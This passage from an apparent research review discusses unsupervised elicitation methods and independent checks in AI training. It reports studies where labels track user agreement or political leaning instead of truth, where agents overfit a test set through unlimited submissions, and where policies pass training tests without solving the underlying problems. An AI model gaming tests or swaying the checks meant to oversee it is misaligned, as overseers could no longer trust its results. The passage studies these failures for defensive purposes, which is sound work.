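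A more dangerous failure can occur when the wrong concept is more salient than the right one. Suppose each question has two conflicting answers, and a user agrees with one of them. Labelling an answer true whenever the user agrees with it produces no contradictions, and the model can easily predict each label from the other labels. These labels could score as well as the correct ones.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods for this weakness. It didn't test internal coherence maximisation, but it included a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found to produce similarly accurate labels. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation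 usually changed accuracy by less than five points. When the task was to judge whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched political leaning better than correctness.

The methods also struggled to detect rare problems. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, all but one method did poorly at separating malicious commands from safe ones. The exception was a probe trained on gold labels for a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. It ranked a malicious command as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Combining gold labels from easy tasks with unsupervised methods helped in some tests, but no combination was reliable. Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures could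 go unnoticed, since developers would most want to use the methods where they have no gold labels to test them.

Even good labels involve some human influence. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of these methods, calls the labelling step unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also expect people to write the principles a model should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended.

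### Keeping the check independent of the policy

Each of these methods needs a check that the policy can't sway by presenting its work differently. An answer key meets this requirement because people set the answer before the policy wrote anything, and a world model can meet it if it doesn't take the conversation as input. Weak-to-strong training and self-generated labels need an outside check, such as gold labels on a sample of tasks, to show whether the model has learned the truth or a convenient substitute. Yang and colleagues warn that the less rewards rely on independent evidence, the easier they are to exploit and the more likely their errors are to be correlated.

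A check can also lose its independence through repeated use. Wen, Qiu and colleagues let their agents submit unlimited predictions, so the agents could tune their methods to the test set. Limiting submissions prevented this only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers recommend using entirely new datasets to test any method the agents find.

Developers who train a policy on a test suite can hold some tests back. If the policy's programs pass 98% of the training tests but only 70% of equally difficult held-back tests, the policy has learned to pass the training tests without solving the underlying problems. Once the held-back tests become part of the reward, developers need new ones.
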